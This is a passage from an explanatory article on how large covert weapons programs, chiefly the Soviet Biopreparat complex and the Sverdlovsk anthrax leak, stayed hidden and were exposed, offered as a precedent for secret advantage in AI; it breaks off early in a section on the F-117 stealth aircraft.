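# How Long Large Covert Weapons Programs Stayed Hidden and How They Were Exposed

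## What it means for a weapons program to be hidden

A covert weapons program is an effort to develop or build weapons while concealing its existence, size or purpose. Several governments have run such programs with thousands of staff or budgets in the billions of dollars. The Soviet Union put a biological weapons complex, Biopreparat, inside its civilian industry. The United States developed stealth aircraft, which radar has trouble detecting, without telling the public. Iraq worked on nuclear and biological weapons, and Libya bought much of its nuclear equipment from a smuggling network around the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. All of these programs eventually became known. They are among the closest precedents for considering whether a state or a company could get well ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence without the rivals noticing.

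A weapons program can be hidden in several senses. The public may know nothing about a program that a foreign intelligence service has photographed for a decade. Or everyone may know that a program exists, but not that it is ten times larger than they think.

### Existence secrets and scale secrets

An existence secret hides the fact that there is a program. With a scale secret, outsiders know or suspect that something exists but don't know its size, purpose or progress.

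The US Department of Defense runs some of its most sensitive projects as "special access programs", which limit access more tightly than their classification level would normally require. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, officials may admit that an "acknowledged" program exists, but the existence of an "unacknowledged" one is itself classified. Timber Wind, a project for a nuclear-powered rocket, was once unacknowledged.

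The Soviet biological program was closer to one whose scale was hidden. American intelligence agencies had reports about it for decades, but the reports were poor. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* discusses a book by the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who rate the intelligence of the 1970s as meager and often dubious, and that of the 1980s as only a little better.

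The legal scholar Pozen (2010) makes a similar distinction in *Deep Secrecy*. He calls a secret "deep" when outsiders do not know that anything is being kept from them, and "shallow" when they know that something is being kept from them but not what it is. Photographs of detainee abuse are a shallow secret if citizens know that an agency is withholding them, and a deep one if citizens have no idea that the agency holds any such evidence. Pozen treats these as the ends of a continuum, where a secret's position depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

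The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who introduced the distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties, also pointed out that people can decide whether a secret is worth looking for only if they at least half-suspect it exists. The same applies to weapons programs, because an intelligence service that suspects nothing has no reason to point a satellite at a particular building. A government that loses its existence secret may still hide the important facts for years, but it then has to hide them from people who are looking.

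### Hidden from whom

A weapons program can be secret from the public, rival governments or international inspectors, and a program hidden from one of these may be known to another. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth fighter for years before publicly admitting that it existed. The Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons program from the American government. Iraq deceived inspectors about its nuclear program, part of which ran near research sites they were visiting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress.

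A government may even hide a program from most of its own legislature. According to the Federation of American Scientists, only eight senior members of the congressional defence committees may learn of a "waived" American special access program.

These audiences often find out at different times because those who know have reasons to stay quiet. Tucker (1996), a former United Nations inspector in Iraq, describes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* how national intelligence officials at first hesitated to share material with the inspectors there because they feared revealing their sources and methods. Even a cooperative government would let only a few senior people see its satellite photographs, since the sharpness of the pictures was secret. An inspectorate can therefore learn of a program well after a friendly government does, and the public can learn of it later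 still.

### Two treaties and the inspections before 1991

Stealth aircraft broke no treaty, and the United States hid them for military reasons, chiefly so that an adversary would not start working on countermeasures. From the 1970s, many governments with biological or nuclear weapons programs had a further reason for secrecy, because they had promised not to have such programs.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office, UNODA. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of such weapons. The convention also bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining them. Article I, in the text that the National Academies reprint, bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather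 than particular germs, so the same culture can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's purpose. The convention created no inspectorate, so a state that broke it risked discovery by foreign intelligence services but faced no routine inspections.

The nuclear rules were stricter. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, signed on 1 July 1968, counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member agrees in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept inspection of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A member may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, so a government that wanted a bomb could legally leave. But leaving would reveal its intention and put its foreign nuclear supplies at risk, and it could avoid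 both problems by staying in and cheating for as long as nobody noticed.

The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, and their main method was bookkeeping. For each part of a plant they compared the material that should be there with the material they could measure:

*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock*

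If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, its records should show 110 kg. If inspectors measure only 102 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for. That is the agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the threshold is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, explain that inspectors aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity, about a bomb's worth of material, in roughly the time a state would need to turn it into weapons-usable form. The target was one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. At the largest plants for extracting plutonium from spent fuel,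 so much material would pass through in a year that accounting alone could not reveal the loss of one significant quantity. The larger limitation was that accounting works only for material that someone has recorded.

The rules on access followed the same logic. Under the model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), there were three types of inspection:

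- *Ad hoc* inspections checked a state's initial report of its material, and shipments in and out of the country.
- Routine inspections could go only to "strategic points" that the agency and the state had agreed in advance, usually with notice of a day or a week.
- Special inspections could reach other places, but only after the agency had consulted the state, and disputes over access could end in arbitration.

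Carlson and colleagues recount that officials at the agency knew a state might run a wholly undeclared program, with no material flowing to or from its declared plants. The officials judged that inspectors would then have nothing to observe, and that governments would never let foreign officials search their territory for secret sites. They left finding such programs to national intelligence services, which would presumably alert the agency. This division of labour was defensible, but it meant that a clean inspection record was very weak evidence that a country had no bomb program.

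Iraq is the standard example. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA's knowledge of the country came from twice-yearly visits to one declared research centre, according to Thome (1992), a former senior member of the agency's inspection staff. In November 1991 a British minister correctly told Parliament that the agency's reports had shown no significant diversion of material, and also that Iraq had got around the safeguards (Hansard, 1991). The agency then began a long overhaul, and in 1997 its board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors access beyond declared sites in countries that accept it.

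### Tools of hiding

The simplest tool is a cover story, a false account of what a site, an organisation or a purchase is for. Iraqi officials told inspectors that their big uranium-enrichment plant at Tarmiya tested high-voltage transformers. A cover story can fail when an expert visits the site and sees that the equipment doesn't fit it.

A dual-use site, which can serve both civilian and military purposes, is harder to identify as part of a weapons program because much of its cover story may be true. Iraq's Al Hakam plant could in fact make pesticide and animal feed. Tucker reports that inspectors were concerned about a spray drier there because it could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but about the right size to stay in the air and lodge in people's lungs.

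Al Hakam also stood in the desert, about 80 kilometres from Baghdad. A remote location keeps away neighbours, journalists and curious relatives, but it offers much less protection against overhead photography.

Compartmentation hides parts of a program from the people working on it by giving each participant only the information needed for their own task. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) describes a tiered version, with "umbrellas" divided into compartments and then sub-compartments, so that someone with access to one part need not learn about the rest. An insider who talks can therefore reveal only part of the program. But commanders cannot plan around a weapon they have never heard of, so the directive also sets up formal procedures for informing them.

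### How secrets come out

The obvious danger to a hidden program is an insider, who may defect and tell another government what they know, or stay in the program and report to an intelligence service as an agent in place. A defector can speak openly, but their information becomes outdated after they leave. An agent can keep sending current information, but the service running the agent has a strong motive to tell nobody, because any public accusation might expose the source.

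Technical collection means satellites, intercepted communications, air and soil samples, and other instruments. How much it detects depends on the program's physical footprint: the buildings, power use, emissions and tests that outsiders can observe. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that this footprint varies greatly between stages of a nuclear program. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, while the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. Outside observers have therefore concentrated on the production of fissile material.

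Analysts also need someone to explain what pictures show. American analysts had images of large saucer-shaped objects in Iraq but could not identify them as electromagnets for enriching uranium until a human source helped.

A program also leaves a procurement trail, the record of purchases, shipments and payments held by its suppliers. A government can burn its own files but not a foreign company's invoices, and UN inspectors in Iraq got useful information from firms that had sold equipment to Baghdad before the war. Accidents are even harder to control. When anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, doctors and families who had no part in any secret saw the illness.

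Inspections can expose a program too, especially when inspectors have the right to go anywhere without notice, as they did in Iraq after 1991. Tucker argues that even this right helps only if inspectors know where to go. Early on, much of that knowledge came from national intelligence agencies, but by 1996 the UN's own analysts were picking most of the suspect sites for surprise visits. Iraq's declarations gave them some clues. Iraqi officials said early on that just 10 scientists had worked on the country's biological weapons. Inspectors noticed that the staff list had bosses and technicians but hardly anyone in between, and eventually established that the program had employed more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

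Finally, the owner may disclose the program. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, puts the total at seven devices, which the country had secretly dismantled by 1991. This list of routes may be incomplete because it draws only on programs that were exposed.

### Counting the years

Different audiences learn of a program at different times, so each case needs three dates. *First suspicion* is when a rival government or outside observer first had specific grounds to suspect the program; general distrust of the country does not count. *Confirmation* is when a rival government or an inspectorate had evidence it treated as conclusive, even if that evidence was bad, as Washington's was on Iraq in 2003. *Public exposure* is when the program's nature became public knowledge through disclosure, admission or published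 evidence. The country responsible may still deny it. Russian officials acknowledged the Soviet biological program for a time under Boris Yeltsin, but later went back to denying it.

Measuring how long a program stayed hidden also requires a starting point. There are at least three candidates, and the choice affects how many programs there are to study. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* lists thirty-one countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons program, seventeen that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons.

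The count of how long a program stayed hidden should start with the leader's decision to build a weapon, because from then on there is something to hide. Leaders do not always leave a dated order, however, and some states spend years hedging, the political scientists' term for building up the technology inside a legal civilian program while putting off the decision about weapons. Where the decision has no date, the count should start with the first identifiable work on the weapon. That work leaves more traces in buildings and purchases, though dual-use research can make its date a matter of opinion. The date of the first usable weapon should be noted separately, since it is what an adversary most wants to know, but counting from it would leave no figure for Iraq and Libya, which never finished a nuclear weapon.

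How long a program stayed hidden can depend heavily on which events mark the start and end of that period. In a hypothetical program, a leader gives approval in 1970, scientists start work in 1972 and the first usable weapon is ready in 1978. A rival gets specific grounds for suspicion in 1975 and conclusive evidence in 1989, and newspapers report the story in 1992.

| Years hidden, counting from | To first suspicion (1975) | To confirmation (1989) | To public exposure (1992) |
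|---|---|---|---|
| Decision (1970) | 5 | 19 | 22 |
| First work (1972) | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| First usable weapon (1978) | none: suspicion came 3 years earlier | 11 | 14 |

A historian could accurately write that this program stayed hidden for twenty-two years, which is the more striking claim, or that its rivals already suspected every weapon it had. The choice depends on whether a program still counts as hidden once its rivals suspect it.

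First suspicion is usually the least certain of the three end dates, because the proof of it is in the files of intelligence services. Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more about the Soviet program from interviews with former scientists and others than from declassified records, and they believe that an unknown number of American reports on the program are still secret. One newly released report could show that suspicion began years earlier.

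## Biopreparat: a biological weapons complex inside Soviet civilian industry

When the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972, its leaders had already approved a large expansion of their biological weapons program. Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that outwardly belonged to the civilian drug industry, did much of the new work. By early 1980, American agencies had specific grounds to suspect a violation, but they did not learn how big the program was until almost ten years later, after a Biopreparat institute director defected to Britain.

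### Why Moscow expanded the program as it joined the ban

The Soviet military had worked on germ weapons since 1928. This early work broke no treaty, and at first the military did not hide it especially well. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, recounts a 1938 speech, reported in Western newspapers, in which the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that the country was "fully prepared" to answer a gas or germ attack in kind. After the Second World War, two captured German intelligence officers told the Americans what they had heard about the Soviet institutes from Soviet prisoners, though some of it was wrong.

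By the late 1960s the program had stagnated. Its scientists still exposed natural germs to chemicals or radiation, kept the deadlier or hardier mutants, and grew those in bulk. Some officials in the Ministry of Defence thought nuclear weapons had made the program pointless.

Zilinskas credits the revival of the Soviet biological weapons program mostly to Yuri Ovchinnikov and his ally, General Yefim Smirnov. Ovchinnikov was a young biochemist who rose quickly in the Academy of Sciences and became a scientific adviser to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which Soviet science was far behind. Former colleagues remembered him saying that the party leadership would give nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon, though Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov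 reportedly sent the leadership a memorandum on using the new biology for weapons. Smirnov had run the biological program for the General Staff since 1954 and needed an argument for keeping it.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stocks in front of reporters, which should have weakened their case. But Soviet officials either did not believe the renunciation or found it convenient not to. When the Soviet health minister toured the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still working on such weapons, and the story in Moscow was that the Pentagon had moved its projects into universities and private companies.

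The United States had helped create this suspicion. In the late 1960s it ran a covert deception campaign implying that it had a secret biological weapons program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists. It's hard to tell how much the campaign mattered. It doesn't appear in any of the Politburo papers that have come to light, and none of the former Soviet scientists historians interviewed had heard of it.

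The treaty may even have made the program more attractive. If the Americans really had stopped, a secret program would give the Soviet Union an advantage that no rival would match, and the treaty provided for no inspectors. This is an inference, because the documents recording the decision are still secret. The accounts of Ovchinnikov's role come largely from scientists, since the generals have refused to talk, and scientists might overstate a fellow scientist's importance.

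In 1971, the Soviet leadership issued a top-secret edict that gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, set up a program to develop biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. This civilian program was real, and it gave the Soviet Union an innocent reason to build laboratories and fermentation plants across the country.

### Institutes, military sites and standby factories

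A new 15th Directorate of the General Staff ran the expanded program. The Ministry of Defence kept its own institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow). It also had a military medical academy in Leningrad, which probably did only defensive work, and an open-air test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea.

Biopreparat did most of the genetic engineering. Its institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, worked on bacteria, and Vector, its institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, worked on viruses. A third institute, at Lyubuchany, studied the immune system. In Leningrad, Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Highly Pure Biopreparations, which worked on peptides and on turning germs into usable preparations. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan developed methods of mass production. The Ministry of Agriculture ran a parallel program for weapons against crops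 and livestock, and institutes of the Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Health contributed research.

Nearly all the staff figures come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, who also defected. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article by the former UN inspector Tucker, sets them out:

| Part of the program | Staff | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Soviet program | about 70,000 | 5 military and 47 other |
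| Biopreparat | about 40,000, of whom about 9,000 were scientists and engineers | most of the 47 |
| Ministry of Defence | about 15,000 | 5 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | about 10,000 | several institutes and standby plants |
| Academy of Sciences | hundreds | 4 main institutes |

Figures for "the size of Biopreparat" can therefore range from 9,000 to 70,000 people, depending on whether they cover its scientists, all its employees or the entire Soviet program. The site counts are also inconsistent. Other counts give Biopreparat alone about 45 facilities, which would leave only two of the 47 for the agricultural and academy institutes, and there were certainly more than two. Some lists probably include ordinary factories with a wartime role that others leave out.

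The factories at Omutninsk, Berdsk, Penza, Kurgan, Pokrov and Stepnogorsk stood ready to produce germs if war came. By 1987, according to Tucker, the complex could have made 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week on orders from Moscow. A country that can start production at short notice needs a smaller stockpile, so there is less for an intelligence service to find.

In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek nevertheless writes that the Soviet Union stockpiled "hundreds of tons" of agent. At 200 kilograms a week, a hundred tons would take almost ten years of continuous production. Both figures can be true if the military's own plants made most of the stockpile, or if much of it was wet material, which weighs more. But one memoir is not enough evidence for the larger figure.

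### How the program hid from its own staff and government

Biopreparat's outermost cover was that it did civilian work. About 15 per cent of its activity was in fact civilian, which was enough to satisfy local people and new employees. The secret institutes had post office box numbers for addresses, and top-level Communist Party papers called biological weapons "special problems".

Employees who noticed that the civilian story didn't explain everything heard a second cover story, that their institute secretly worked on defence against germ attack. This fitted most of what they could see. Defensive research is legal under the treaty and involves many of the same activities as weapons research, such as growing dangerous germs and spraying them at animals. It also explained the guards and the secrecy.

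Only people with an "F clearance" officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, 30 of about 4,200 employees had one. Many more must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, later said that only a babe in arms could have failed to understand what the work was for. But employees who had only guessed had no documents, and may have known nothing about the institutes in other cities.

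Two KGB departments in every institute controlled its records and all communication with the outside. Scientists at the military institutes learned that the treaty existed and that the Americans were supposedly breaking it. Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them about the treaty. The party newspaper *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force in 1975 but did not print the text of its prohibitions.

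Officials outside the program knew very little about it. Zilinskas writes that biological weapons had a higher classification than nuclear ones because the Soviet Union could never admit to having them. He notes that from 1990 to 1993 American researchers held many interviews with former Soviet officers and analysts about Soviet military planning, yet the two volumes of results do not contain the word "biological". Some interviewees may have kept quiet about the program, but others probably never knew of it.

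Soviet diplomats had to defend a position without being told the facts behind it. Alibek recalled delivering a written denial in 1990 to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov replied that he knew who Alibek was and what Alibek did, and that nothing in the document was true.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak and the tainted-meat story

In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began falling ill with fever and difficulty breathing. Many died within days. Doctors identified anthrax on 11 April. The city's military microbiology institute, Compound 19, lay at the northern end of the affected area.

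The authorities blamed meat from infected animals. Posters and newspapers warned residents against uninspected meat, and officials burned the meat they found in vehicles entering the city from the south. But fire brigades also washed trees and the outsides of buildings, and workers asphalted unpaved streets, measures that fitted this explanation poorly. Clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

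News reached the West early in 1980, first through a Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt. Soviet medical and veterinary journals then published articles about an outbreak among livestock that had spread to people through meat. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented a fuller version to American scientists. They described 96 human cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 skin infections, with 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases.

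The account was plausible because anthrax had occurred naturally in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and animals south of the city had died of it that April. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had pressed Moscow for years to allow an independent investigation, attended the American meetings with several colleagues. They left thinking the Soviet doctors had made a reasonable case but needed more evidence.

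### How scientists traced the release

Meselson's team finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. They rebuilt the confiscated medical record from other sources (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). They checked a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate their families, against gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. They also interviewed the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. After removing three people whose tissue samples did not support an anthrax diagnosis and adding one unidentified man, they counted 66 deaths. They also found 11 survivors.

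The team then worked out where each person had been when they breathed in the spores. They knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, some of whom had survived. They placed day workers at their jobs, and pensioners and night workers at home. This put 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it.

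The cases of five army reservists helped to date the release. The men neither lived nor worked in that part of the city, but they had attended classes at a neighbouring army base, Compound 32. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April and the men went home each evening, so they must have breathed in the spores during the daytime that week. According to weather records from the city's airport, 2 April was the only possible day before the first people fell ill when the wind blew along the strip. During the rest of the month it blew from that direction less than 2 per cent of the time.

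Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages along an extension of the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. From the map, the same cloud appeared to have infected both the animals and the people. The Soviet government had blamed the human cases on the animals.

The scientists also estimated how much had escaped. Their model of a drifting cloud gives the spores that a person would inhale as

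*spores inhaled = Q × exposure factor × breathing rate*

where *Q* is the number of spores released and the exposure factor depends on the wind and the distance. At a ceramics factory about 2.8 kilometres downwind, roughly 2 per cent of the workers in one large building died. On one reading of experiments with monkeys, a dose of about nine spores would kill 2 per cent of people. For workers that far away to inhale nine spores each, *Q* would have to be about 4 billion, which weighs only a few milligrams. Other assumptions about how anthrax infects people give a figure 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

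The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported that Meselson called the findings "definitive proof". They proved that the spores came through the air from Compound 19, but the team wrote that what the compound was doing with anthrax remained to be learned. Officials there told Russian journalists that they had been developing a vaccine, which would have been legal. A few milligrams could have escaped from either a vaccine laboratory or a weapons plant.

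The usual explanation of the Sverdlovsk accident comes from Alibek, who told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He also said that deaths could have reached the hundreds of thousands if the wind had blown towards the main part of the city. That is hard to believe, because even if everyone in the city had received the dose that killed 2 per cent of the workers in the ceramics building, about 24,000 people would have died. Alibek had far better access to the program as a whole than any other source, but his large numbers deserve some caution.

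### What Western agencies believed in the 1980s

American intelligence quickly reached the right conclusion about Compound 19. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a declassified paper from March 1980, reports that an interagency committee concluded there was a "high probability" of an active biological weapons program at the Sverdlovsk facility. The State Department dissented. It accepted that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence that the facility was still producing them.

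In January 1984 the Reagan administration formally told Congress that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. Many American scientists were not convinced, partly because the administration had presented Sverdlovsk together with "Yellow Rain", an allegation that Soviet allies were spraying fungal toxins in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Scientists had found serious problems with the evidence for Yellow Rain. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) called the evidence for the government's charges "largely discredited" and complained that officials kept repeating both allegations mechanically.

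Estimates of the death toll varied widely. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a later scholarly review, cites the official Soviet count, a figure of about 105 from witnesses, and one of as many as a thousand from one article. In 1988, a reader comparing the larger numbers with the visiting Soviet doctors' detailed tables could reasonably have trusted the doctors.

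Moscow lost part of its secret in 1980 but kept the program's scale largely hidden. Even the agencies that were right about Sverdlovsk had evidence about only one military institute, which gave them little idea of the tens of thousands of people working under Biopreparat.

### Pasechnik's defection and the Kremlin's reply

In late October 1989 Pasechnik, the director of the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain. Over several months of debriefing, he described the scope of Biopreparat and its work on genetically engineered germs. His knowledge was current, and as head of a major institute he knew far more than an ordinary scientist. The British shared this information with Washington.

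Soviet officials understood what he could reveal and started preparing for questions. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published internal papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official. In a draft note of 19 December 1989, officials recorded a decision to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, although the note also hinted at a possible link to the military compound.

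On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft resolution to 15 people, proposing to tell the West that the outbreak was under investigation and to exchange some information with the Americans. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected. He wrote that there had been no accident and that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had biological weapons. Karpov backed down the next day, blaming "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and the ministry dropped the passage. Two party officials commented that Karpov had had no right to disclose such information even to the 15 people on the list.

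On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest, telling the Soviet Foreign Ministry that they had information about a large-scale secret biological weapons program. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent President Gorbachev a letter about the program. Hoffman describes the letter as very selective and takes it as evidence that Soviet officials lied to one another, and even to their president. It isn't clear how much Gorbachev knew before then.

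The denials continued all summer. On 17 May the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took the American secretary of state, James Baker, to see the monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed the military's virus institute. In the car, Baker handed him a paper on what the United States knew. Shevardnadze replied that he didn't think it could be so but would check. President Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker supplied another paper in July. Officials then met twice in Zaikov's office to draft a reply, and on 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons."

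By then Shevardnadze's denial can hardly have been meant to convince London or Washington, where officials had spent months with Pasechnik's evidence. It may still have helped Moscow by protecting the military from having to open its sites and avoiding a public confession while Gorbachev was negotiating over Germany and nuclear arms. Western leaders also preferred to settle the matter quietly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. Bush had not even mentioned biological weapons when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. Both sides kept the program from the public for more than two years.

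### Site visits, Yeltsin's admission and a second defector

The first British and American visits to Biopreparat sites took place in January 1991, after long negotiations. The Soviet side had been preparing for foreign visitors since at least November 1986, when the Politburo, expecting a future chemical weapons treaty to bring inspectors, discussed a timetable for destroying its biological stockpiles and bomb-filling machines. Work on removing them ran from 1989 to 1991. Hosts at the institutes still gave false explanations of what the visitors saw, and the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived.

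The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, knew about the old cover story firsthand because he had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. On 11 April 1992 he acknowledged the program and ordered it to end. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the anthrax outbreak. The head of the committee Yeltsin had set up to oversee disarmament then publicly doubted this.

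Russia later named several of the sites, including Obolensk and the institute in Leningrad, in a declaration to the United Nations, but Britain and the United States were not satisfied. The Spectator (1993) obtained a private letter of 24 August 1992 in which the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the acting head of the State Department, Lawrence Eagleburger, told their Russian counterpart that they remained "very concerned".

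Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992, some months after Yeltsin's admission, so he cannot have exposed the program, but he did reveal its scale. Pasechnik had run one institute, whereas Alibek had been second in command of Biopreparat and had earlier managed one of its largest production plants. He could describe the standby factories, the staff numbers and how the parts fitted together.

### Why suspicion took ten years to become confirmation

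Much of the evidence about Sverdlovsk was available long before 1992. Meselson's team got the weather data from an American archive in Colorado, and Soviet journals had reported in 1980 that livestock south of the city had contracted anthrax. An analyst could in principle have noticed that the wind on 2 April blew from the military compound towards the affected farms. But nobody could be sure that 2 April was the day of the release without knowing where the human victims had been. That information was in families' memories and pathologists' notes in Sverdlovsk, where foreign investigators could not go.

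Even a complete map in 1980 would have shown that a military institute had released anthrax, but not the purpose of the work, which determines whether it violated the treaty. Satellite images have a similar limitation. A fermenter for vaccine looks much like a fermenter for weapons, and the civilian biotechnology program provided many legitimate reasons to build fermenters.

The lack of a senior insider seems to have delayed confirmation more than Moscow's refusal to properly discuss the outbreak or the American government's habit of overstating its case, though both added to the delay. Apart from the 1980 assessment and the 1984 charge, the Western position changed very little for most of a decade. Then Pasechnik, a senior insider, arrived, and within seven months two governments were confronting the Kremlin over a "large-scale" program. The Sverdlovsk accident may have made his account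 easier to believe, so it probably contributed to the confirmation too.

The small number of potential defectors may explain why no such person is known to have come sooner. The program employed tens of thousands of people, but only a tiny group both knew its purpose and could reach a Western embassy, and they lived under KGB supervision in a country that few citizens could leave. The 30 cleared employees at Vector are a better guide to the number of potential defectors than the 70,000 people in Alibek's total. Other insiders may also have talked earlier, in reports that remain classified.

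### What remains unknown about the military sites

Western experts eventually saw many of the civilian sites, but they never entered the three main military institutes. In September 1992 Russia promised Britain and the United States access to these institutes. Its negotiators then demanded detailed rules for the visits and reciprocal access to American medical laboratories overseas, and by 1996 the process had ended. Russia again denies that the Soviet program was offensive and has made it a crime to disclose information about it.

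The American government believes the program never ended. The U.S. State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) assesses that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program and that it "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. According to the department, renovation of the old virus institute at Sergiyev Posad continued in 2024, and Russia has never declared any of its military biological sites in the annual reports that treaty members exchange. Arms Control Today (2005) reported a similar American finding twenty years earlier.

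In October 2024 the *Washington Post* published satellite images of a major expansion at Sergiyev Posad. The arms-control group NTI, in *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency*, considered the expansion consistent with a high-containment laboratory, a secure place for handling the most dangerous germs. A country could want such a laboratory for defence, public health or weapons.

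RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets*, from September 2026, reports on another site, a closed scientific facility affiliated with an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the Russian military. The Russian-language version, Radio Svoboda's *Биологи в военной форме. Кто изучает вирусы на секретном острове*, adds that builders worked on the facility, on an island in a reservoir, from 2021 to 2025, and that a military man heads it. The claim that it works on weapons comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

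Like the evidence about Compound 19 in 1980, the public evidence about these places shows fenced-off military biology facilities and a government that won't explain them. The State Department may have much better information that it cannot publish. On the public evidence alone, an offensive program is plausible but unproven, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas acknowledged in 2012 that the truth might be less bad than people fear.

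### The three dates

The years of concealment should be counted from 1971, when a secret edict created Biopreparat. Suspicion first arose by March 1980 at the latest, the date of the American assessment of Sverdlovsk.

Confirmation is harder to date. The period between Pasechnik's arrival in late October 1989 and the joint protest of 14 May 1990 is a better choice than January 1984, because by then two governments had evidence of the program's nature and size and acted on it. In January 1984 the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but the accusation rested on weak public evidence and did not describe anything like the real program. Public exposure came with Yeltsin's admission.

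| | Date | Years after the 1971 decision |
|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | by March 1980 | about 9 |
| Confirmation | between late October 1989 and 14 May 1990 | 18 to 19 |
| Public exposure | 11 April 1992 | about 21 |

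## American stealth aircraft: the F-117 and later classified designs

Unlike Biopreparat, the American F-117 "stealth" fighter broke no treaty, and the United States hid it mainly to delay Soviet countermeasures. The government did not acknowledge the aircraft until November 1988, five years after it entered service, but trade magazines had reported the project before the first test aircraft flew. The F-117 was mostly a scale secret, because outsiders knew roughly what the Air Force was building but not its shape, how many there were or how well it worked.

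### From a computer program to a squadron

By the early 1970s, radar-guided missiles had made it very dangerous for aircraft to attack a well-defended country. Soviet-made defences destroyed many American-made aircraft in Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. In 1974 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started looking for an aircraft that radar could detect at only a tenth of the usual distance, according to *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021).

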